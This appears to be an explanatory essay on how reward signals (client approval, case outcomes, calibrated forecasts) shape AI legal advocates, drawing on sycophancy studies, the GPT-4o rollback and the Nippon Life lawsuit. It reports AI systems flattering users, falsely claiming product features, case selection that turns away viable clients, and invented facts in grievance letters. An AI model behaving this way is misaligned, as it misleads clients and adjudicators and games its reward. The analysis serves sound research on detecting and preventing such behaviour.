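# Training signals for AI advocates: client approval, case outcomes and calibrated merit forecasts

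## AI advocates, merit and training signals

An AI advocate is an AI system that helps a person bring a grievance, complaint or appeal, for example against an employer, an insurer, a landlord or a public authority. It may be a specialised legal product or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. It tells the client how good the case is and drafts the documents. An adjudicator then decides the claim. The adjudicator may be a manager, an ombudsman, a tribunal, a court or an automated system, depending on the forum. Developers shape how an AI advocate assesses cases and drafts documents by rewarding some answers over others during training. They could reward it when clients like its answers, when clients win, or when its forecasts of the rulings prove accurate. A system that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

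In an invented example, Dana, a warehouse supervisor, wants to file a grievance because her employer refused to pay her £2,000 annual bonus after she resigned. The bonus scheme covers anyone who had not given notice by 30 June. Dana told her manager on 2 July that she was resigning, but her personnel file gives the date as 28 June. To assess the case, the AI advocate has to find the rule that governs the bonus, see that the dispute depends on one date, ask what evidence Dana has of it, and estimate how likely the employer is to uphold her grievance. To draft the grievance, it has to write a letter that sets out the relevant clause, the error in the file and the sum she wants. Doing one task well will not help Dana much if the system does the other badly, for example by missing that she has no proof of the date or by burying the date under four pages of employment law.

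### Merit and win probability

Merit is whether a claim ought to succeed, given the true facts and the rules that apply. Dana's claim has merit because she gave notice after 30 June. Its win probability, the chance that the adjudicator will uphold it, may still be low because the personnel file is the only document and the employer is judging its own record. Suppose she finds a text message to her manager dated 2 July. That would raise her win probability sharply without changing the claim's merit. The mismatch can also favour the client. If Dana had really resigned on 28 June and the file wrongly showed 2 July, she would probably win a bonus that the rules do not give her.

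How wronged Dana feels is also a separate matter. She may be angriest that a colleague with a worse record got his bonus, which has no bearing on the clause. An AI advocate usually has only the client's account to go on, which mixes feelings with facts. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, checks a model's advice against both the client's account and the court record, because advice can address everything the client raised without testing the client's version.

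Both mismatches occur in real disputes. In *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, from the legal news service Law360 Pulse, the Ohio defence lawyer James Tyminski describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who filed five or six very long amended complaints against his firm's client. He suspected that she had used AI to help write them. The court struck most of the complaints and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought her claim was viable and believed that a lawyer would have recovered something for her. Debt collection can produce the opposite mismatch. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* describes bulk suits by a handful of companies that aim to win by default, which happens when the debtor never answers. Courts often do little to test the evidence before entering a default judgment, so a claim for the wrong amount can succeed.

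Pursuing a claim out of conviction can be expensive if the claim lacks merit. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered Sadnan Khan to pay A$1,230 in costs after he took the supermarket chain Aldi to the commission over his dismissal. The commission found that he had relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have realised was doomed.

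A merit forecast is a win probability that an AI advocate states before the ruling and offers to the client as an estimate of the claim's merit. The advocate gives a win probability because it can be checked against the ruling later, whereas nobody can look up the merit of a claim.

### How people use such tools now

*Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025), from the law firm Irwin Mitchell, reports a poll of 200 HR professionals in the UK. Sixty percent suspected that AI had played a part in at least one grievance. One in three had dealt with a tribunal claim or other litigation that they believed the employee had used AI to prepare, and 52% found AI-drafted grievances harder to resolve, citing legalistic language and a lack of personal context. The firm's opening sentence states that 60% of businesses had handled AI-generated grievances,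 which is more than the poll supports, because respondents reported only what they suspected.

Those managers see the draft but rarely the chatbot's assessment of the case. Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises employers, thinks it quite likely that employees who draft with AI also use it to gauge their chances at tribunal. In Mondaq's *How AI Is Creating Unrealistic Expectations In Employment Disputes*, Ben Doherty of the Scottish firm Lindsays says he has seen people turn down sensible settlement offers because a chatbot overstated what their case was worth, and then lose at the hearing. These are lawyers' impressions, and nobody has counted such cases. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) describes the prevalence of legal advice from chatbots as unknown and finds no empirical evidence on its quality. Acas, the body behind the code of practice for British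 workplace grievances, opened a consultation in July 2026 on whether the code or its guidance should address AI, according to Mondaq's *How AI Is Changing Employment Disputes In England And Wales*.

Better data are available for the US federal courts, where two 2026 studies examined people who sue without a lawyer ("pro se", or self-represented, litigants). In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those of prisoners. The self-represented share of filings stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2022 and reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and plaintiffs rather than defendants accounted for nearly all of the increase. The growth was mainly in categories such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a well-organised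 complaint, and there was little change in patent and securities cases.

To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, over 1,600 randomly drawn complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people but leans towards lawyers, so 18% is not an estimate of AI use among the self-represented. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark behind the detector did not include legal text. The single flag among the 800 older complaints partly answers the worry about false alarms, but it does not show how much AI text the detector misses.

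*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same rise in about 2.8 million filings. The share of self-represented plaintiffs went from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. The study detects AI prose differently, by scoring 12,842 self-represented complaints on three features: even sentence lengths, words that AI systems overuse, and a wide vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score above the detection threshold, so the relevant figure is the increase over that baseline, which was 13.9 percentage points among complaints not written on a court form.

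Outcomes for self-represented litigants hardly changed between the two periods. Among cases that closed within 180 days of filing, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed under 1%. Cohen-Sasson compared flagged with unflagged complaints from the same post-ChatGPT years. The flagged complaints cited more law (a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words against 4.40) but did worse. More were dismissed (61.1% against 53.6%), and more ended before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Win rates were 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for unflagged ones, but the difference means little because it rests on about three wins in 47 judgments and 28 in 333. These rates are far higher than Shah and Levy's because they exclude cases that ended without a judgment for either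 party.

The two sets of results are more consistent than they appear. Flagged complaints made up about a sixth of the closed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher among them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss an increase that small.

Cohen-Sasson offers three possible explanations for why the flagged complaints fared worse, but says that the study's design cannot distinguish between them. Chatbots may add citations and legal form without the specific facts that a federal complaint needs, which would be a failure of drafting. They may make drafting so easy that people file weaker cases. Or they may agree with clients who overrate their claims, which would be a failure of assessment due to sycophancy (bending an assessment towards what the user wants to hear).

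Neither study shows that AI caused these outcomes, or even the rise in filings. Shah and Levy disclaim a causal estimate because everyone gained access to the tools at once, leaving only earlier years for comparison. Household debt was also rising, and self-represented filings grew during the Great Recession too, as Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts pointed out to Law360 Pulse. Neither study identifies which tools people used, let alone what their developers had trained them on. The dismissal figures are consistent with a chatbot that had learned to please its users, but also with several other explanations.

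### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible response. A reward is a number attached to a response. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely, regardless of what earned the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Its predictions then serve as the reward. *LexReward* (2026) adapts this method to legal text, using preference pairs that come from rubric scores for style, legal content and reasoning instead of people's choices.

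Three rewards are available for an AI advocate:

- An approval reward comes from the client's rating of an answer, or from the client's preference between two answers.
- An outcome reward comes from the result of the case, such as a win, a win rate or money recovered.
- A forecast reward scores the merit forecast against the later ruling, using a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score.

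Dana could supply the first on the evening she asks for advice. The other two have to wait for her employer's ruling.

No published experiment appears to have trained a grievance or legal assistant separately on client approval, case outcomes and calibrated merit forecasts, then compared the results. The closest work trains models to predict rulings. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, in two ways. One version earned 10 points for correctly predicting a court's final order and nothing otherwise. For the other, a larger model scored its reasoning against a rubric of the legal issues in the case. On the test set, the rubric reward raised the model's score from 4.02 to 4.77, and the reward for correct orders raised it to 4.31. The rubric version also predicted the orders more accurately. *LegalEvolver* (2026) uses an "outcome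 reward" for matching the law articles, charges and prison terms in judgments, which measures whether the prediction was right, not whether a client won. Neither experiment includes client approval, and both reward correct predictions rather than calibrated probabilities. The comparison of the three rewards therefore rests on theory and on evidence from related tasks.

### A mix of 1,000 clients

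In a hypothetical example, 1,000 clients bring claims to an AI advocate. 200 of them have an 80% chance of winning, 300 have a 40% chance, and 500 have a 5% chance. A client who files gains 10 units by winning or loses 3 by losing, and a client who doesn't file gets 0. Filing is therefore worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 units to a client with an 80% chance of winning. The same calculation for the other groups gives the table below.

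| Group | Clients | Win probability | Expected wins if all file | Expected value per client | Expected value for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 80% | 160 | 7.4 | 1,480 |
| Middling | 300 | 40% | 120 | 2.2 | 660 |
| Weak | 500 | 5% | 25 | −2.35 | −1,175 |
| All | 1,000 | 30.5% | 305 | 0.965 | 965 |

For a client with win probability *p*, filing is worth 10*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 13*p* − 3, which is positive when *p* exceeds 3/13, about 23%. The middling clients should therefore file, even though they will lose more often than they win. If only the strong and middling clients file, the total is 2,140 units, more than double the total when everyone files, but the weak group gives up the 25 wins it would have had.

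The mix is much more favorable to clients than the federal courts are. It omits settlements and assigns no value to being heard, which Cohen-Sasson argues can matter to a litigant who goes on to lose. It uses one flat figure for every cost of losing, from the $405 fee for filing a federal case to an order like the one against Khan. It also sets each client's probability of winning but not the merit of their claim, so some of the 500 weak clients may have just claims and poor evidence, as Dana did before she found the text message.

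## Rewarding the client's approval

An approval reward is easy to collect, because the client is already in the conversation and can rate an answer with one click. The objection to using it for grievances is a chain of four claims:

1. Clients rate the advice before the adjudicator rules, so they do not yet know whether it was sound.
2. They tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.
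3. Training makes the kinds of answer that earn higher ratings more common.
4. The AI advocate therefore learns to tell clients that their grievances are valid, whatever the merits.

Developers currently collect ratings before clients know how the advice turned out, but they could collect them later. OpenAI explains in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to ChatGPT's answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *RLHS* that they know of no advice chatbot trained on ratings that customers give after seeing how their decisions turned out. Asking clients to rate the advice again after the ruling would change what the system learns, though not always for the better.

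### Whether people rate agreement higher

The closest evidence concerns personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from a Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot also left people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends.

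Commercial systems already tend to side with their users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

A one-sided account of a quarrel is a fair stand-in for a grievance, but the experiments only compared a chatbot that sided with the user with one that sided against them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint of the same title that they instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral answers as support. The experiments therefore show that people prefer hearing they were right to hearing they were wrong, but not how they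 would rate an answer like "you have a 40% chance, and it depends on one date". Participants also had nothing to lose by believing a flattering answer, whereas a client who may have to pay costs has some reason to want the truth.

Ordinary preference data show a weaker preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score answers in three public datasets by how much they validated the user. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which people chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which they chose the more agreeable one. The table gives this margin for all claims and for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader rated invalid.

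| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that people generally reward flattery. The 23.4% is still a concern for an AI advocate, because Chatbot Arena's voters are real users and an unfounded grievance is usually an invalid claim about how somebody else behaved.

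They also point out that rewarding a model for agreeing with many valid claims can teach it to associate agreement in general with reward. This could happen with the mix of 1,000 clients, because half of them should file, so half of the encouraging answers would be correct and deserve the clients' approval.

### How training amplifies the preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when such a preference grows during training. RLHF pushes the model towards higher rewards while penalising movement away from the base policy, which is the model before it trains on the reward. A parameter β sets how hard RLHF pushes. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

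Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with that multiplier among the base policy's own answers. In other words, the agreeing answers have to be the ones that tend to get the larger multipliers. When β is small, the condition reduces to a comparison of two averages. If *q* is the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, then:

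change in *q* ≈ β × *q*(1 − *q*) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

The difference in the last bracket is the mean reward gap. Suppose the base policy tells one of the 500 clients with a 5% chance that the claim is strong in 30% of its answers. If those answers earn a reward of 1 and the discouraging ones earn 0, the full formula raises the 30% to 54% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 2. Reversing the rewards lowers it to 14% at β = 1. If the base policy calls the claim strong only 1% of the time, the original rewards raise that to just 2.7% at β = 1, so a model that is already sure of its assessment has little sycophancy to amplify.

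Averages can be misleading under heavier training, because the multiplier grows so quickly with the reward that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

The gap comes from the raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. If the reward model can fit those choices, the gap depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement in these pairs. The reward can therefore favour correction even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correcting answer 95% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are about −0.11, so the reward favours correction. Including a few grievances with a flaw that the client can see at once, such as a deadline that passed a year ago, could do much to keep an approval reward from favouring agreement.

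Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge a correct one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

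They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward, to check whether the gap predicts behaviour. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts that leaned towards agreement and fell on those that leaned towards correction. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

The reward favoured the truth on most prompts. But these were trivia questions, and a reward model may well have learned the answers in training. It has no way to check whether Dana resigned on 28 June or 2 July, so it may rely more on other features that predict a good rating. Nobody has measured this for grievances.

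Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, an agreement penalty that training subtracts from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the right penalty gives the one closest to the policy from ordinary RLHF. In the example above the penalty is 1, which brings the share of encouraging answers back to 30% but no lower. They did not test the penalty, and it would be awkward to apply here because it covers only prompts in which the user is mistaken. The developer would have to know which grievances lack merit before training the system to assess merit. A penalty on all agreement would teach the system to discourage Dana as well.

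### When the author is also the rater

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because those answers sound supportive, or because the raters share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, and independent raters should produce less sycophantic models. They don't test this. A client is in that position when they rate an assessment of an account they wrote and believe.

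The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are relevant to the conjecture but don't settle it. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid interpersonal claims by far the largest margin. Across all claims, however, the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF leaned further towards agreement. The datasets differ in too many other ways for either comparison to isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt.

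Optimising for some reward models can reduce sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked a model to comment on poems and varied only whether the user claimed to like or dislike them. They picked the best of up to 32 answers using Starling-RM, a reward model its developers trained on AI-generated preferences. As the number of candidate answers grew, the chosen comments followed the user's opinion less. With UltraRM, a larger reward model trained partly on human preferences, sycophancy increased. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have escaped human raters' bias, or may have been too small to learn it. The Starling-RM result fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which optimisation reduces sycophancy whenever the reward favours correction. However, Starling-LM, a chatbot its developers trained against Starling-RM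 by reinforcement learning, was marginally more sycophantic than the model it started from.

Replacing the client with an AI rater can also lead a model to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose grading criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

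### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April. The company found that the updated model not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. All of this would be bad behaviour in an adviser to someone who has just fallen out with an employer.

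In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the new thumbs-up signal weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions with real users. OpenAI therefore relied too much on user approval both in training the model and in deciding to release it.

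This is a developer's diagnosis of its own product, not a controlled experiment. But it shows that early ratings can plausibly lead to more agreement outside a laboratory, and that a company can miss this while looking at the approval figures.

### Advising all 1,000 clients to file

Suppose one AI advocate advises all 1,000 clients to file, while an honest one advises only those with strong or middling cases to file. To compare their approval rewards, assume that 90% of clients approve of advice to file and 60% approve of advice not to.

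| Advice | Approvals before any ruling | Wins | Losses | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone should file | 900 | 305 | 695 | 965 |
| Only strong and middling clients should file | 750 | 280 | 220 | 2,140 |

The flattering advocate gets 150 more approvals but leaves its clients 1,175 units worse off. All of that loss is in the weak group, which wins 25 more cases and loses 475 more. The approval figures are invented, but the flattering advocate would still earn more reward under any figures in which clients prefer encouragement, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens after the rating.

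The flattering advocate still does better than if nobody filed a claim, which would be worth 0. Even indiscriminate encouragement does some good in total if most of these people would never have filed without help. But if the strong clients would have filed anyway, most of the cases it adds are losing ones.

### Satisfaction and utility in simulated advice

Liang and colleagues watched this divergence develop during training. They built three tasks in which a chatbot helped customers choose products, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all of this information, but customers had to ask for it. A customer who chose nothing scored 0, and one whose choice failed their stated requirement scored −1. A suitable choice scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

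A large language model simulated the customers and picked the preferred conversation from each pair. The team collected 11,000 of these preferences for each task and used 10,000 to train smaller models. When the simulated customers judged right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily through training while true utility fell. In the shopping task with Llama-2-7B, average utility ended below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did.

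The paper is named for its alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates the consequences of the customer's decision and the rater sees them before judging. For instance, the customer might learn that the television lacked 8K. With this method, satisfaction and utility rose together. An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. The simulated consequences can come from a model without access to the chatbot's sales talk, so inflating expectations no longer raises the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate.

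They also tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in a shopping exercise. Participants rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
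| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, which matters most for an AI advocate, people could barely tell the good adviser from the bad one at the time. The training raters in this experiment were AI models, so a rater's inability to check the facts is enough to cause the problem, even without human vanity.

### Ratings after the ruling

If the developer asked clients to rate the advice after the adjudicator had ruled, the ratings would at least punish the worst flattery. Of the 500 weak clients who file on bad advice, 475 lose, and few of them are likely to rate that advice highly.

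But a lost grievance is weaker evidence of bad advice than a television without 8K. In the shopping task an honest chatbot could read the answer off a table, so a customer who ended up with the wrong product had usually been badly advised. An honest advocate can only estimate chances. It should tell the 300 middling clients that they have a 40% chance of winning and that filing is worthwhile, and 180 of them will then lose. If they mark the advice down because they lost, approval becomes an outcome reward and penalises sound advice. This is a real possibility, since Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy after a favourable result. The advocate could then raise its average rating by talking the middling clients out of filing, which would leave them 660 units worse off.

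Clients might instead compare the ruling with what the advocate led them to expect. Suppose a client's rating equals the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the advocate's stated win probability. If the true win probability is *p* and the stated one is *f*, the average rating is *p* − *f*, which is highest when *f* is 0. An advocate trained on these ratings would learn to understate every client's chances, because clients who expect less are happier with either result. Ratings given before the ruling push the forecast up and ratings given afterwards can push it down, but there is no reason to expect a mixture of the two to make it accurate.

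Nobody appears to have tested how clients rate honest advice that preceded a loss. The shopping study did not include this situation, and its participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. Clients who take advice not to file would likewise have no ruling to judge it by. Simulated rulings might help, but a single simulated loss would be as unfair a test of a sound forecast as a real loss.

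### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in Illinois alleges that this tendency to agree caused harm. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* bases its account largely on the complaint by the insurer Nippon Life. Graciela Dela Torre settled a dispute with Nippon over long-term disability benefits in January 2024, and the case was dismissed with prejudice, which normally bars a second claim. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, but he refused because she had signed a release.

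She then allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the settlement, which Nippon alleges ChatGPT drafted. The court denied the motion. According to the complaint, there were dozens of filings across that case and a second lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon as a defendant. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking in order to collect training data. Nippon wants a court order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

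The essay concludes that her preferred story dictated ChatGPT's assessment "by design", which goes further than the allegations support. Nippon's theory is about engagement, and nothing in the account connects the answer to user ratings. One conversation also can't establish sycophancy, because ChatGPT might have misread the lawyer's letter in the same way for someone who hoped the lawyer was right.

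### Testing for preference sensitivity

The essay proposes telling the difference by giving a system the same facts and neutral task twice, once with a user who hints at the answer they want. The tester checks that the conclusions, confidence, authorities cited, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended action stay the same. The tester also changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether Dela Torre signed the release, and checks that the answer changes. The tester counts disagreeing by default as a defect too, and treats a refusal to engage as an answer.

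For Dana, one version of the prompt would mention how badly she wants to hear that she has a case, and the other would not. The advocate should give her the same win probability in both. If the tester changes her resignation date from 2 July to 28 June, the advocate should call her claim unfounded. The tester would have to repeat this over many trials and long conversations, because a system can pass on a single question and still drift as the client keeps talking. Background information also matters. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

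The essay reports no results for its test, although the poem prompts that Papadatos and Freedman used work on the same principle. For grievances, the test can miss optimism that applies to every client. Almost everyone who asks about a grievance hopes that it is valid, so an advocate trained on approval could learn to be optimistic whether or not the client hints at the answer they want. If it gave Dana an 85% chance in both versions and called the claim unfounded once the date moved, it would pass, even if claims like hers succeed only 40% of the time. Detecting this optimism requires comparing the advocate's forecasts with actual rulings. Hiding the client's wishes from the part of the system that assesses the claim would not remove the optimism either, if the system had already learned it in training.

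### What clients can judge

A client's opinion is still useful. Dana knows better than any adjudicator whether the advocate understood her account. She can tell when it has confused the date of her conversation with the date in the file, when it has invented a meeting, and when she cannot follow its explanation of the clause. She can also tell it that a curt answer made her want to give up. A ruling would reveal little of this and would arrive too late to fix the letter. Clients who decide not to file can give such feedback too. Some of it concerns faults that HR professionals complain about in AI-drafted grievances, such as the lack of personal context.

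An advocate can respect a client and still tell them, kindly, that their claim will probably fail. Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of the AI's replies separately from their verdict, and found that warmth did not significantly change how strongly participants believed they were in the right. Co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters that what matters is what the AI tells people about their actions (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*).

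A developer could therefore replace "was this a good answer?" with narrower questions about whether the answer was clear, courteous and accurate about the client's own story. The verdict would probably still influence the replies. Participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated it as more capable and more honest, and they called it objective about as often as other participants called theirs objective. Questions the client can answer by checking, such as whether the letter gives the right date, should be less affected than questions about how competent or fair the advocate seemed.

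## Rewarding case outcomes

An outcome reward arrives with the ruling, so an AI advocate earns nothing from it by telling clients what they hope to hear. But "the result of the case" can mean several things, and developers who reward different ones will get different advice. Four are easy to confuse:

- The win rate is the share of filed claims that succeed.
- The number of wins ignores how many claims failed.
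- Money recovered adds up the sums that winning clients receive.
- Net value is what clients gain by winning minus what they lose by losing.

The table works these out for the mix of 1,000 clients, in which a win brings 10 units and a loss costs 3.

| Who files | Claims | Wins | Win rate | Money recovered | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clients only | 200 | 160 | 80% | 1,600 | 1,480 |
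| Strong and middling clients | 500 | 280 | 56% | 2,800 | 2,140 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 305 | 30.5% | 3,050 | 965 |

An advocate rewarded for its win rate does best by helping only the strong clients, which leaves the middling ones 660 units worse off. If the reward is the number of wins or the money recovered, the advocate does best by getting everyone to file, which leaves the weak clients 1,175 units worse off. Only a reward for net value favours the advice that serves the clients best as a group.

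Rewarding wins and rewarding money recovered are equivalent here because every win is worth the same, but real claims differ in size. A 20% chance of £50,000 is worth £10,000 on average, while a 90% chance of Dana's £2,000 bonus is worth only £1,800. If a human reviewer has time to check only one of the two letters, a reward for money recovered favours the larger claim.

It also matters whose financial gain the reward measures. Red Sky Health (2026) sells an AI system that corrects and resubmits denied insurance claims for hospitals, and charges only when the hospital recovers revenue. Claimable, a company whose AI writes appeals for patients, has signed deals with four drugmakers, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. A drugmaker makes a sale when an appeal for its drug succeeds, so a reward based on those sales would favour appeals for expensive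 drugs over appeals for cheap ones that patients need just as much.

### The filing threshold under each reward

Each reward sets a win probability above which advising a client to file raises the AI advocate's expected reward. If the reward is the number of wins or the money recovered, that threshold is zero, because a loss subtracts nothing.

Suppose an advocate rewarded for its win rate has *W* wins from *n* claims and adds a client with win probability *p*. Its expected win rate rises when (*W* + *p*)/(*n* + 1) > *W*/*n*, which simplifies to *p* > *W*/*n*, the advocate's current win rate. An advocate that wins 80% of its claims therefore lowers its expected win rate by taking any client with less than an 80% chance of winning, however much that client stands to gain.

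Let *p* be the probability of winning, *G* the gain from winning and *L* the loss from losing. Filing has positive expected net value when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 3, this gives the earlier threshold of 3/13, about 23%.

This threshold differs from client to client. Dana has already left her job, so an internal grievance might take only £50 worth of her time, and her threshold would be 50/2,050, or about 2.4%. Somebody who risks a costs order as large as the sum they are claiming should want at least a 50% chance of winning. To reward net value, a developer would have to find out what each client stands to lose, and rulings rarely record the time spent on a claim or the settlement offer turned down. The developer can calculate a win rate from a list of rulings alone, and can also use it in advertising.

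None of the four rewards scores the win probability the advocate states. An advocate trained on net value could tell all 300 middling clients that they had a 90% chance. They would file, as they should, and the advocate would get the same reward as if it had told them 40%, unless the reward also counted any settlements they refused out of overconfidence.

### When case selection follows

Case selection means raising measured success by taking easy cases and turning away or neglecting hard ones. An advocate can do this only if it influences which cases are counted, for example by refusing a client, talking them out of filing, or giving them so little help that they drop out.

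Training can produce this behaviour without anybody intending it. Suppose a developer collects results from filed claims only, scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and reinforces advice according to whether the result beats the average. At first everyone files and the average is 0.305. Weak clients average 0.05, so training makes the advocate less likely to advise them to file. Conversations that end without a claim never enter the data, so nothing counteracts this. Once weak clients stop filing, the overall average rises to 0.56. Middling clients average 0.40, which is now below the overall average, so the advocate begins to discourage them too.

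A real client files one claim and gets one ruling, so the developer can't compare the outcomes of several answers to the same client. Such a comparison would remove the drift, because the difficulty of the case would be the same for every answer.

If neglected claims still count toward the reward, an advocate gains from neglecting them only when the saved effort wins more cases elsewhere. A caseworker with forty hours a week faces that choice constantly. Each extra letter takes an AI advocate little effort, so it has less to gain from neglect, except where a case needs something scarce, such as a human reviewer.

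Suppose an employer or a public agency assigns the cases and counts every one. The advocate can then raise its win rate only by changing rulings. Much of what it would learn is behavior that clients want, such as asking Dana whether she has a text message from 2 July. But a letter falsely claiming that she confirmed her resignation by email that day might work just as well, and it would then earn the same reward.

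Even the net-value reward can favour deception. If invented details raised the weak clients' chances from 5% to 25% and all 500 filed, they would win 125 cases instead of 25, and their combined net value would rise from −1,175 to 125. That total excludes the losses of employers and insurers who would pay money they did not owe. A tribunal that caught and punished enough of the inventions would make them unprofitable, but a busy manager reading one letter may check very little.

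Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots are an example of how this can happen, because raters could not check the chatbots' claims about the products. Adjudicators are harder to fool when they have their own records and hear from the other side. The risk is greatest for facts that only the client knows.

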